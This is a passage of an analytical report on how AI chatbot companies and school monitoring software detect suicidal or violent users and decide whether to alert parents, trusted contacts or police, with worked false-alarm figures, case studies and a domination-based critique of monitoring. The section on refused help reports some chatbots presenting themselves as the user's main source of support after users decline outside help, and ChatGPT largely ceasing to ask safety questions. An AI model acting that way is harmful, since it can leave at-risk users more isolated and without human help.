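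The test shows that parents shouldn't take the absence of an alert to mean that their child is safe. Neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation, so a father who saw one in the morning couldn't tell whether his daughter had been in danger at midnight or the previous afternoon.

A proper test of sensitivity would treat each account as one person, and clinicians would decide beforehand which of the invented teenagers a parent ought to hear about. With about 100 teenagers in that group, testers could estimate sensitivity to within ten percentage points. Testing specificity would take many more accounts, because false alerts are so rare for each user. If 100 harmless accounts produced no false alerts, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 30,000 false alerts among a million users. To show that the rate was below the 0.05% in the first example, testers would need about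 6,000 harmless accounts without a single false alert.

The company can count its false alarms by asking recipients what they found, but it doesn't know whom it missed. In the example, 150 of the 988,665 people the software didn't flag were in danger. Reviewers who picked unflagged users at random would have to read about 6,600 people's conversations to find one of them. They could invade less privacy by reading only conversations that came close to the threshold, or by asking volunteers who agreed to share their chats whether they had been in danger. Before the new alerts launched, Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* noted that OpenAI hadn't said how often its systems fail to send an alert when they should. The later assessment found that the company had still published no safety data on individual features.

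### False alarms in schools

American schools have used similar software for much longer. Programs from companies such as Gaggle, GoGuardian, Bark and Securly look for signs of self-harm in what pupils do on school devices and accounts. According to RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024), schools use this software on millions of pupils, generally in the background. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* cites a survey in which nine in ten secondary school teachers said their schools monitored pupils online. Newsday reported that about 1,500 school districts use Gaggle.

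Companies rarely publish their false alarm rates. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports figures for one district, obtained through a public records request. Gaggle alerted schools in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents over ten months. School officials decided that almost two-thirds were not a problem, including more than 200 false alarms caused by homework.

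Roughly one alert in three was therefore worth looking into. This is about half the share in the invented example, even though Gaggle also uses people to check what its software finds (Education Week, 2021). By the threshold formula, alerts that are right one time in three do more good than harm if a false alert does less than half as much harm as a correct one does good. In Lawrence, that depended on how the schools responded to the alerts. The officials may also have misjudged some cases, since a frightened pupil could pass off a real cry for help as homework.

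Some of the false alarms did little harm. Natasha Torkzaban told Lurye that Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health". Others were more humiliating. The school called pupils from a photography class to the principal's office because the software had detected nudity in their pictures. The software had already deleted the pictures from their school accounts, so only pupils who had kept copies could show that the pictures contained no nudity. A wrongly flagged pupil should never have to rely on her own backup to clear her name. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms, which may also have made the software miss more real problems.

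The worst case in the investigation happened in Tennessee in 2023. Friends had teased a thirteen-year-old girl about her tan and called her Mexican. She replied in a school chat with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans, which Gaggle detected, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother said that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and that the girl spent the night in a cell. Her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day, and she later told her mother she had thought they hated her. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

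The alert concerned danger to others, so it wasn't protective monitoring in the strict sense, but the same software also looks for signs that students are in danger themselves. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school hadn't used the product as intended and should have treated the joke as a teachable moment. He may be right, but Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. A company that sells to schools in such a state has to set its threshold for the response the law requires, even if it would prefer a gentler one.

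A true alert can also hurt a child. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. They led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under a state law for people who may be a danger to themselves or others. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember these examinations as traumatic rather than helpful. Officials took about one alert in seven seriously enough to have a child hospitalised, but these figures don't measure whether the children were better off.

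Nobody knows how many children such software misses. Researchers from RAND wrote in Time that no study had examined this, and that nobody documents what schools and police do after an alert or how the pupils fare. In Polk County, the number may be large. If a quarter of its pupils were of high-school age and 9% of those had attempted suicide, the rate that American high-school students report nationally, about 2,250 would have made an attempt, more than four times the number of alerts. Some of the alerts may have gone elsewhere in the district, and many of the pupils who had attempted suicide would have written nothing on a school computer.

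Supporters can reply that saving even a few lives is worth many false alarms. School officials in Lawrence said that Gaggle had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Anne Costello, a member of the school board, said that "sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good". The threshold formula weighs that trade, but it needs a figure for the harm of false alarms, which schools could collect. RAND advises them to record false positives, police involvement and disciplinary actions, according to District Administration.

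Even a correct alert leaves a record that other people may see. When reporters from The Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked a Washington state school district what Gaggle had flagged, the district inadvertently gave them almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted pupil documents. Newsday reported that the files had no password or firewall, and anyone with the link could read them. Such a leak harms pupils whether or not the flag was right, so the risk of one should count against every alert.

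### Predicting suicide from medical records

Hospitals have more detailed information about their patients than schools have about their pupils, and researchers have tried for years to use it to predict suicide. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records, mostly from health services and insurers. In the studies that followed groups of patients, the software flagged 45% of those who died by suicide and 46% of those whom a hospital later treated for self-harm. Its specificity was 95% for both.

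A test with these figures has a likelihood ratio of about nine or ten. The researchers worked out how often a warning would be right at different ratios, depending on how common the outcome was over a year:

| Outcome and group | How common | Right at a ratio of 10 | Right at a ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 13% | 43% |
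| Suicide after hospital care for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 51% |
| Self-harm after hospital care for self-harm | 16% | 66% | 91% |

Spittal and colleagues concluded that the software is too inaccurate to screen patients or decide who gets treatment. It was no better than the questionnaires doctors had used for decades, which many clinical guidelines advise against. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias, so the real accuracy could be lower.

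The table also casts doubt on a Gaggle spokeswoman's claim to Education Week that the company had saved 1,408 lives in a year. Gaggle had counted reports from schools and flagged material that contained a "clear and definitive" suicide plan. But only about 2% of people who have been in hospital for self-harm die by suicide within a year. If the children with plans faced the same risk and every alert worked perfectly, the alerts would have saved about 28 of them, which would still be a considerable achievement.

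An earlier review, *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data*, was more positive. It covered 104 studies and judged that the software achieved "good prediction" on average. In the studies that reported the figure, 41% of the people the software flagged turned out to have suicidal thoughts or behaviour. But that percentage depends heavily on how common the outcome is among the people studied, and suicidal thoughts are much more common than suicide. The average sensitivity in the review was 68% and the average specificity 81%. At a base rate of 0.15%, software with those figures would be right about once in 190 flags.

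The way researchers choose their subjects can also affect how common the outcome is in a study. Spittal and colleagues point out that many studies compare equal numbers of people who did and did not harm themselves. In such a study, alerts from software with a likelihood ratio of 9.2 would be right about 90% of the time, but they would be right only 16% of the time in a group of patients where 2.1% harm themselves. A company that quotes the accuracy of its monitor should say what share of the people in the test were in danger.

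In the million-user example, a chatbot monitor that did only as well as the software that predicted self-harm would flag 690 people who were in danger and 49,925 who were not, so only 1.4% of its flags would be right. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the hospital software tried to predict what patients would do over the following months from records such as old diagnoses, while a chatbot monitor reads what somebody has just written. Noticing that a person has described a plan is easier than predicting that she will carry it out. But noticing the plan doesn't tell the company how likely she is to act on it, and hospital research gives little reason to expect software to predict that well.

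The best argument for using weak predictions is that the response may be cheap and harmless. Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation in which a programme of contacting patients and following them up could be cost-effective even if the software caught just 17% of those at risk, with a specificity of 95%. A friendly phone call has a low *C*, so a low *p* is enough to justify it. They object that most of the people who needed the call would still not get one. They would rather hospitals assess the needs of every patient who has harmed themselves and offer them all follow-up care. A chatbot company could similarly give every teenager an easy way to reach a human helper, without trying to predict who will need it.

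### Asking the person first

Companies can also improve an alert by asking the person about it. Alongside, a wellness chatbot for schools, does this when its software detects possible danger. According to *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, the chatbot tells the pupil that it is concerned and asks, "did I get that right?" A pupil who says yes can choose what is happening from a list. If she confirms a severe problem, the chatbot asks how serious it is, refers her to a hotline and helps her make a safety plan, while the system alerts school staff. If she says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours to check that it was a false alarm.

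In the million-user example, suppose that 60% of the 1,350 people who were rightly flagged answer yes to such a question, and that 2% of the 9,985 who were wrongly flagged also answer yes, as a joke or by mistake. The company can immediately send 810 correct alerts and about 200 false ones, so 80% of these alerts are correct before anyone has read a conversation. Reviewers then check the denials as accurately as before.

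| Invented figures | Right alerts | False alerts | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review only | 1,080 | 499 | 420 |
| Ask, then review the denials | 1,242 | 689 | 258 |

Asking catches 162 more people and sends 190 more false alerts, which is worthwhile unless a false alert does nearly as much harm as a correct one does good. It also lets most correct alerts go out without waiting for a reviewer. But reviewers still have almost as much to read, because more than 10,000 people say no.

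The figures depend on people answering honestly. A girl who knows that "yes" will bring in her mother may convincingly say no, so asking might cause reviewers to miss more people like her. A company could test this by asking a random half of the people it flags. If it clearly explained what each answer would lead to, some people would say no to avoid the result, but those who said yes would be asking for help themselves.

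## Choosing who is told and how much

A girl who answers yes still needs help, and the company has to decide whom to involve. It can leave the matter between her and the chatbot, or bring in a friend, a parent or the police. Other people can often do more for her than a chatbot, but bringing them in gives her less say in what happens.

### Six possible responses

| Response | Who finds out | When it is a good first step |
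|---|---|---|
| Talk with the user | Nobody new | Nearly always, unless she has already hurt herself |
| Offer a crisis line | Whoever answers, if she calls | She may be suicidal but seems safe for now |
| Encourage her to tell someone she trusts | Whoever she picks | She is distressed and knows somebody safe |
| Alert a contact she chose earlier | That contact | The danger looks serious and she won't reach out herself |
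| Alert a parent | The linked parent | The danger looks serious, and she is a child with a safe parent |
| Call the emergency services | Police or an ambulance crew, and often her family | She could die before anyone else reached her |

A sensible rule is to choose the least intrusive response that is likely to work in time, so a company shouldn't make every user go through these responses in order. A man who writes that he has just swallowed a bottle of pills needs an ambulance, and a chatbot that began by asking about his week would delay it.

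Talking has the smallest downside for the user, and it helps the company choose among the other five options. The chatbot can ask whether she has a plan, whether she is alone and whom she would want to know. But Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT had largely stopped asking such questions on teenagers' accounts. Among its replies to prompts that warranted a crisis resource, the share ending with a question fell from 28% before the teen version launched to 2% afterwards. The downside of talking is that it may delay other help, or the user may come to rely on the chatbot alone.

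A crisis line connects a user with a trained person without telling anyone she knows, but she has to make the call. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only a minority of people who saw a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide went on to call. A phone number is therefore a weak response to someone in serious danger.

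Encouraging a teenager to tell someone lets her decide whom to tell and what to say. The chatbot can help by drafting the first text message. After ChatGPT's teen version launched, the share of replies that involved a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94% on prompts that warranted a crisis resource, while the share that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. A good reply would usually do both, because some teenagers have no adult they trust.

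An alert to a chosen contact can get help to someone who can't bring herself to ask for it, but the contact may be asleep, far away or prone to panic. A parent can usually do more, such as sit with her overnight, lock away the medicine and take her to a doctor. But a parent can also punish her, and in a few cases a parent is the reason she is in danger.

When the danger is only to the user, a company that has to call for help should ask for an ambulance or a mental health crisis team rather than the police, if one can arrive in time. The police can find a person at three in the morning and get through a locked door, but they may also take her to hospital against her will, and neighbours may see it happen.

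### When the user says no

Many people will refuse the gentler responses. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to such refusals by running 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user first disclosed suicidal thoughts, ranging from a wish never to wake up to an intention to die that day. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

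Every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply, but they differed greatly in whether they continued after the user refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 refusals out of ten, while Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01, so it almost always stopped at the first refusal. An earlier version, Claude Opus 5, gave one user crisis numbers and then, when the user preferred to keep talking to it, replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere."

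How often a chatbot repeats its advice is a poor measure of how well it looks after a user. The Claude models rarely recommended outside help after a refusal, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about it in only 0.7% of its replies once the subject had changed. A user who is given the same phone number ten times may close the app. But the chatbots that stopped repeating their advice soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could leave the user more isolated.

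When a user refused help, the chatbots rarely asked why. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to get outside help, 173 (2%) asked what stood in the way. This seems the most useful question a chatbot could ask at that point. Many of the adults in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey did not want to burden anyone, and a chatbot could tell such a person that crisis line staff have chosen to take these calls. If money is the obstacle, it can suggest a free service. The user might also answer that she is afraid of the person the company was about to alert.

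The chatbots' persistence depended partly on how serious the disclosure was. They kept recommending outside help through 1.26 more refusals, on average, when a user had expressed an intention to die than when a user had expressed a passive wish to be dead. The odds that they would bring up outside help again during the talk of medieval history were also about ten times as high.

Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the instructions and safeguards that companies add to their apps, so a user of ChatGPT or Gemini might get different replies. A real person might also soften or explain a refusal, which their simulated user never did. They did not test whether persistence leads anyone to seek help. In all five comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer one persisted less, so a company should repeat this kind of test whenever it changes the model.

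A company that can send alerts about its users should not send one automatically when someone declines a crisis line, because users would learn to say they would call and then not do it. The decision should depend on how much danger the user seems to be in. A refusal still matters because it rules out a gentler response that might have been enough.

### Where parents and experts disagree

In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked when a chatbot company should notify parents. After five pilot interviews, they interviewed eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology. The participants read extracts from real conversations between people aged 13 to 21 and AI characters on Character.ai.

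Most of the experts wanted a graded response that kept parental alerts for crises. Ordinary sadness or loneliness would lead to advice or a link to a professional. One expert would answer a passing mention of self-harm with a hotline and tell parents only if it became a pattern, but another thought any talk of suicide should lead to a report, as it would in counselling. The experts worried that heavier oversight would stop teenagers from talking, and pointed out that some parents would overreact or wouldn't know how to help.

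Many of the parents wanted to hear about much more, including sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing role-play. One wanted an alert about "even ... the most minor conversation". Parents tended to treat a single worrying remark as a high risk, while the experts looked at whether it kept coming up.

Alerting parents after a pattern and alerting them after a single message suit different dangers. Loneliness or dependence on a chatbot becomes apparent over weeks, and a company that alerted parents to one sad evening would send many pointless alerts. But a girl may describe a plan to kill herself only once, so a system that waited for a pattern could alert her parents too late. A company can reasonably alert a parent to one explicit plan and handle everything milder inside the conversation.

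With so few participants, the interviews can show why people disagree but not how many hold each view. The researchers also didn't interview any teenagers about alerts. The parents understandably want more information, since they would have to live with a missed case. But the arguments for overriding a child's wishes are much weaker when her life isn't at risk.

### A fourteen-year-old who is afraid of her father

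One of the invented teenagers in Common Sense Media's test was Amara, who is fourteen and suicidal. Her mother is dead and she lives with an abusive father. She tells ChatGPT that no one is there for her and asks for a plan to end her life. One of the testers' messages, evidently hers, reads "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now" and then adds that this might be fine.

The testers counted a missing alert as a failure for all four characters. That seems right for everyone except Amara, whose only living parent is her father. If the linked account were his, sending nothing would be safer than sending the standard alert, even though it would leave her without help.

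The alert could put her in more danger. Her father might take it as an accusation and hit her, or take away her phone and with it her only confidant. OpenAI doesn't send parents the conversation, but he would know from the alert where to look, and if he forces her to unlock her phone he can read everything she has written about him. She would also have learned that her warning made no difference, so she might not warn anyone again.

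A default that suits most families can be wrong for her. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an alert does 20 units of good if the parent is safe and 60 units of harm if the parent is abusive. If 5% of linked parents are abusive, the average alert does 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 60 = 16 units of good. But the company should stop alerting a parent when the chance of abuse is above 20 ÷ (20 + 60), or 25%.

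Some teenagers would invent abuse to keep an alert from their parents. But even if 70% of those who said they were afraid had made it up, alerting their parents would do more harm than good on average (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 60 = −4 units). The company should therefore act as if Amara is telling the truth when it decides whether to contact her father, even if it can't tell whether she is. It still has to find somebody else to help her.

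Alerts could go to an adult other than a parent, but ChatGPT doesn't offer teenagers this choice. If it did, Amara could have named an aunt or a teacher when she linked her account, on a screen that her father couldn't see. An aunt could come round that evening, but she might ring Amara's father, not realising how dangerous he is, so the alert would have to warn her not to. Currently, if Amara unlinks her account to protect herself, OpenAI notifies her father.

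*A professional.* A counsellor from a children's helpline could join the chat, judge the danger she faces from herself and from him, and involve child protection services. An expert in Yu and colleagues' study suggested offering a direct chat with a human professional to make seeking help easier. This would probably be the best choice for a girl who has nobody else, but it costs money, and the counsellor would need to be available at night. American professionals who work with children generally have to report suspected abuse, so the counsellor should tell her this before she says more. Her father may be furious when an investigation begins, but a social worker can plan for her safety before he hears about it.

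The chatbot could ask Amara first, because she knows better than the company who is safe to tell. It could say, "Is there an adult who could help you tonight without making things worse at home?" This takes a minute, and she might name someone. She might also name nobody, or name the boyfriend she has just found out is cheating on her.

These options work best together. The chatbot should ask her straight away and bring in a counsellor while it waits for the answer. If she names a suitable adult, the counsellor can contact that person with her. If she says she has taken something, or describes an immediate plan and then stops replying, the company should call the emergency services and tell them that her father may be dangerous, because they might otherwise leave her in his care.

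Most abused teenagers won't be as explicit as Amara. Before sending an alert, a company could therefore ask every linked teenager whether there is any reason not to contact her parent. It should ask only when she can safely take a moment to answer, and it should never show the answer to the parent.

### What an alert should say

A recipient who knows only that something is wrong may do the wrong thing or nothing, but sharing the whole conversation reveals a great deal that has nothing to do with keeping the person alive. OpenAI tells recipients very little and includes none of the conversation in its alerts to parents or adult contacts. In one alert from Common Sense Media's test, it told the parent that ChatGPT had "recently detected a prompt" that might relate to suicide or self-harm. OpenAI's guide for adult contacts, *Being someone's trusted contact*, describes a similarly general message.

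The testers complained that OpenAI's alert left out the time of the conversation. OpenAI also sent no further alert when the account kept discussing the same subjects. In Yu and colleagues' interviews, parents and experts preferred context and advice to raw transcripts. Their suggestions included a short summary, a risk level and a count of how often the problem had come up, though some parents also imagined being able to read the logs.

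Some details help a recipient much more than others for the privacy they cost.

| Detail | How it helps | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the conversation | A father can decide whether to wake her or wait until breakfast | Almost nothing |
| How urgent the reviewer thinks it is | He can choose between a talk, a night at her side and an ambulance | A little |
| A method she mentioned | He can lock up the tablets | More, but only about the danger |
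| What has upset her | He may avoid saying something hurtful | Often what she most wanted to hide |
| The whole conversation | He can judge the danger for himself | Everything |

OpenAI could add the first two with very little loss of privacy for anyone. It should
include the third when the method is within reach, provided it has told the user in advance that it may share this. A notice that the company would report only that suicide "came up" would not cover it. The company should usually leave out the fourth. A girl may be in despair because she is gay and thinks her parents would reject her, and an alert that explained this would reveal to them that she is gay before she was ready.

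Here is an alert for the imaginary chatbot, written for the mother of a girl called Maya who has no reason to fear her:

> **Please check on Maya now.** At 11.40 tonight, Maya wrote something to our chatbot that suggests she may be thinking about suicide. One of our staff has read it and is worried, but we could be wrong. She mentioned tablets at home. Please put away any medicine she could reach. Ask her calmly whether she is thinking about killing herself. Asking won't put the idea in her head. Try to listen before you suggest anything. Please don't punish her, take her phone or ask to read the chat. If she has hurt herself, or you can't find her, call an ambulance.

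The advice about asking follows OpenAI's guide for trusted contacts, which also warns against making someone feel guilty or judged, for example by telling them how much their death would hurt the family. The guide suggests that a contact who can't reach the user try another trusted person. But a contact who doesn't know how old or urgent the warning is can't easily tell how hard to try.

A father who sees only a summary can't check whether the company has misread a joke, and he may confront his daughter over nothing. The company can reduce this risk by admitting that it may be wrong and by letting the daughter see exactly what it sent him, so that she can explain the misunderstanding.

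### When the danger is to someone else

These choices concern a person who may hurt herself. If a user plans to hurt someone else, his wish for secrecy counts for much less, and it makes more sense to tell the police, since a friend may be unable to stop him. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes how OpenAI made this distinction in 2025. ChatGPT would steer users who talked of hurting themselves towards help, while reviewers could tell the police about an imminent threat to other people.

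According to *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026), a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and its reviewers reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home, and on 30 September prosecutors charged her with a felony under a law on written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. She later said she used AI like a "diary", according to the sheriff.

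Anthropic apparently knew of a named target and a new weapon, which makes its report to the police easy to defend. Nobody can know from the published accounts whether the user would have acted. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, she was apparently unaware that Anthropic's staff could read her chats. If so, she thought she was writing only to herself. Reporting a user to the police can turn a private confidence into evidence for a prosecution, which is a good reason to set a high threshold for reporting and to tell users plainly that it happens.

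OpenAI made the opposite decision about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that the company had banned her account in June 2025 without telling the police. Canadian police alleged that the following February she killed eight people and injured about 25 before killing herself.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that software had detected the attacker's account and sent it to human reviewers, who banned it but did not find "credible and imminent planning". After police published her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. The ban hadn't kept her off ChatGPT, and nobody outside the company had learned of the danger.

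Press reports of what she wrote go further than the letter. Wilkins says she relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the shooting. This could be true even if the reviewers saw no imminent plan in June, because she may have planned it later on the second account. O'Leary does not describe what that account contained.

According to O'Leary, OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for police reports by the time of the letter, so that reviewers could refer a user who hadn't named a target, a method or a time. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* presented this change as a promise about the future. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to police if it discovered the account today. The company also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact and to get better at detecting banned users who return.

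The new rule might have given the police eight months to act, though no one knows what they would have done. It will also produce more reports about people who were never going to hurt anyone. A company can accept more of these mistakes when many lives may be at risk, but it shouldn't apply the same rule to suicidal users, because a police visit may itself harm them.

Users may not distinguish between the two kinds of case. A man who reads about the Florida arrest might decide never to tell Claude that he wants to die. The two can also overlap, as at Tumbler Ridge, where the attacker also killed herself. Reviewers therefore need a separate procedure for each danger, and a user who is a danger both to himself and to others needs medical help as well as a police response.

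### What companies publish about their thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their thresholds in words:

| Company and recipient | Published threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, a parent | Signs of acute distress or serious concern about self-harm |
| OpenAI, a trusted contact | Talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern |
| OpenAI, the police | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
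| Anthropic, the police | A good-faith belief that sharing data is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property |

Anthropic's wording comes from its privacy policy, which sets out when the company *may* share data but doesn't commit it to doing so. The wording doesn't require imminent danger, and "any person" includes the user, so it would allow Anthropic to contact the police about someone who was a danger only to himself. For cases of violence, OpenAI also describes an in-depth investigation with "structured criteria" before it makes a report, but it hasn't published the criteria.

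*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. With over a billion people using ChatGPT each week, that is roughly one referral for every five million weekly users. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no baseline. Readers can't tell from the figure whether OpenAI is cautious or careless unless the company also publishes how many cases its reviewers considered and what the police found.

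Governments also ask OpenAI for user data, though seldom in an emergency. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests in the first half of the year, or about 14 a quarter, and 766 other requests. Although the periods differ, the company seems to start most of the urgent contact itself, so in an emergency its threshold for making contact matters more than its rules for answering the police.

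OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report on violence in early 2027. It is also preparing to pause the accounts of users who repeatedly fixate on violence, and to alert parents when it pauses a linked teenager's account. A similar report on self-harm would be at least as useful. It could include how many alerts went to parents and trusted contacts, how many recipients found the person in danger, and how many users said the alert had made things worse.

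### What the law requires

Companies send most of these alerts by choice. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The law, SB 243, as passed in 2025, also requires operators to publish their crisis protocols and, from July 2027, to report each year how many referrals they have made. It doesn't require them to tell a parent or the police. New York has required AI companions to have a crisis protocol since November 2025.

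All 17 chatbots in Nepal and colleagues' study recommended outside help when the user first disclosed suicidal thoughts, the step California's rule covers. The researchers note that current laws don't specify what a chatbot should do when the user refuses. A company could therefore obey the rule even if its chatbot dropped the subject one message later. An annual count of referrals won't reveal this, because it includes referrals that users turned down.

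Reporting duties are stricter for crimes against children. US federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find. OpenAI sends its reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which reviews them and passes them to the police. The company made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, though several can concern the same user. The federal duty covers sexual exploitation, so it wouldn't normally apply if Amara wrote that her father beat her.

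In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This could cover a planned shooting, but not a user who is a danger only to herself. It is unclear how far a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting.

American laws that require warning a patient's intended victim were written for clinicians, and Tennessee's law on threats of mass violence applies to schools. A chatbot company can't assume that either covers it, but it also can't assume that courts will never extend a similar duty to it. California's SB 243 doesn't require a company to alert a suicidal teenager's parent, so for now a company that does so there has to justify both the alert and its choice of recipient.

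## Keeping protection from becoming control

A company that alerts parents by choice can change what it alerts them about. OpenAI has already added eating disorders and violence to its original alerts about self-harm. Each addition may have been sensible, but the teenagers with linked accounts had no say in it. Even a monitor that rarely sends alerts can leave the people it watches dependent on its operator's goodwill.

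### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks this kind of dependence is itself a loss of freedom. In an interview with Persuasion, an online magazine, he traced the idea to ancient Rome, where being free meant having no master. The Romans illustrated it with a slave whose master was kind. Even if the master never gives an order and the slave goes where he likes without interference, the slave is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it.

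Pettit calls this condition domination. *Republican Children* (Brooks, 2024) quotes him as saying that it "requires only that someone have the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in your affairs". Interference can also happen without domination. A speed limit interferes with drivers, but it doesn't put them at another person's mercy if citizens control the law. On Pettit's later view, power is arbitrary when the people subject to it don't control it. On an earlier version, which suits children better, power is arbitrary when nothing makes it serve the interests of the people subject to it.

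One imaginary monitor has sent three alerts about a girl, under rules she helped to write, and an outside body can overrule it. Another has never sent an alert about anybody, but its owner may read whatever she types and tell anyone about it. The second monitor dominates her more, even though it has interfered with her less.

To be free in Pettit's sense, a person must be safe from interference even if the party with power over them changes its mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls this the robustness requirement. A chatbot company might change its mind after a lawsuit, a takeover or a government demand. A reviewer who asks only how the company uses its monitor today is relying on the company's current goodwill.

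One difficulty with treating the power to interfere as domination is that almost anyone could interfere with us if they tried. A class of students could drive their professor out of the room, yet it would be silly to say that they dominate the professor. Philosophers call this the problem of cheap domination. One answer is that the students would first have to organise themselves, and none of them has reason to expect the others to join in. This answer doesn't apply to a company whose software already reads every message, with reviewers on duty and a mother's phone number on file, because the company is already organised to interfere.

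A girl may have a practical reason to care about a power that nobody uses against her, because people who depend on someone's goodwill may watch what they say. If she still writes as freely as before, only the moral objection to being under that power remains, and a reviewer has to weigh it against the lives a monitor might save. *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* (Gheaus, 2020) treats freedom from domination as one good among others, so the reviewer can take the objection seriously without letting it decide every case.

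### Parents have this power too

Parents seem to dominate their children under this definition, since they decide where a child lives, what she eats and which adults she sees. Yet most people don't think this makes childhood slavery. So either domination isn't always wrong, or the theory's definition is too broad because it includes ordinary care. And if parents may hold this much power, it is hard to see why they shouldn't also use a monitor.

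Brooks replies that parental power need not be arbitrary. Parents may choose a diet or a religion for their child, but only within limits that citizens can debate and change. Their authority is also meant to raise an adult who can run her own life, and it should shrink as she gets closer to doing so. Under Roman law, which lacked such limits, a father kept his authority over the household even if he went insane.

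Gheaus concedes more to the objection. Parents make many decisions in private, and some serve the parent instead of the child. Preventing this would mean watching parents constantly, which would destroy the intimacy that children need. Gheaus concludes that even a good upbringing involves some domination, and that we should keep it to a minimum. One way is to give every child several adults who care for her and can't shut one another out. A girl whose father treats her unfairly could then go to a godmother who doesn't need his permission to see her.

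Gheaus excuses some unchecked power in parents because checking it would deprive the child of a valuable closeness with them. A company can't use the same excuse, because a monthly audit of its mistakes would not spoil any closeness between the software and the girl. The excuse is also weak for a parent who secretly reads a son's messages, since doing so isn't part of being close to him.

### Six tests for a reviewer

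The reply to the objection is that people can check power without abolishing it. A reviewer can look for six such checks on a protective monitor.

| Test | Question to ask | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed purpose | Which dangers does it look for, and who can add to the list? | A school uses data gathered for safety to punish swearing |
| Least information | Could it protect her as well with less? | A parent gets whole conversations when a short warning would do |
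| End date | When does it stop unless somebody renews it? | An app installed for a twelve-year-old is still running when she is nineteen |
| A way to contest a flag | Can she see it, answer it and have it corrected? | The same song lyric sets off an alert every month |
| Exit without penalty | What does she lose by leaving? | She loses her phone or her place in a class |
| An independent stop | Who else can halt it? | Only the seller and the buyer can switch it off |

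Safety measures are sometimes hard to tell apart from discipline. Nearly a third of the parents in Burke and colleagues' survey restricted a child's use of a device after an alert about suicide risk. A father who takes his daughter's phone is protecting her if he does it because a stranger is urging her to hurt herself, but punishing her if he does it because he is angry about what she wrote. A reviewer can ask whether the response removes the danger named in the alert. Companies can help by not sending parents material they might punish a child for, such as a record of bad language.

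An end date means the people who want the monitor have to justify renewing it. Without one, the girl has to ask for the monitoring to stop, which may make her look as if she has something to hide. A six-month limit after a crisis would give her family a natural time to discuss whether they still need the monitor.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouses where software sets workloads and cuts the hours of slow workers, who typically can't contest its decisions. If monitoring software keeps flagging a girl for the horror stories she writes and nobody will hear her side, she is in a similar position. She can contest a flag after an urgent alert is sent, so hearing her side need not delay it. If she turns out to be right, the company should tell whoever received the alert and correct its own record.

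A child can be free to leave monitoring without penalty even if leaving has consequences, such as a notice to her parent. Taking away her phone until she rejoins is a penalty, because it is meant to make her stay.

The independent stop matters most, because without it the company can drop the other five whenever it likes. The outside body might be a panel of clinicians and young people with a contractual right to suspend a type of alert. It would need to see the company's error data, and its members' pay should not depend on sales. The panel could wrongly suspend alerts that save lives, so it should give reasons for each suspension, and parents should hear immediately that the alerts have stopped.

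### When protective software hides

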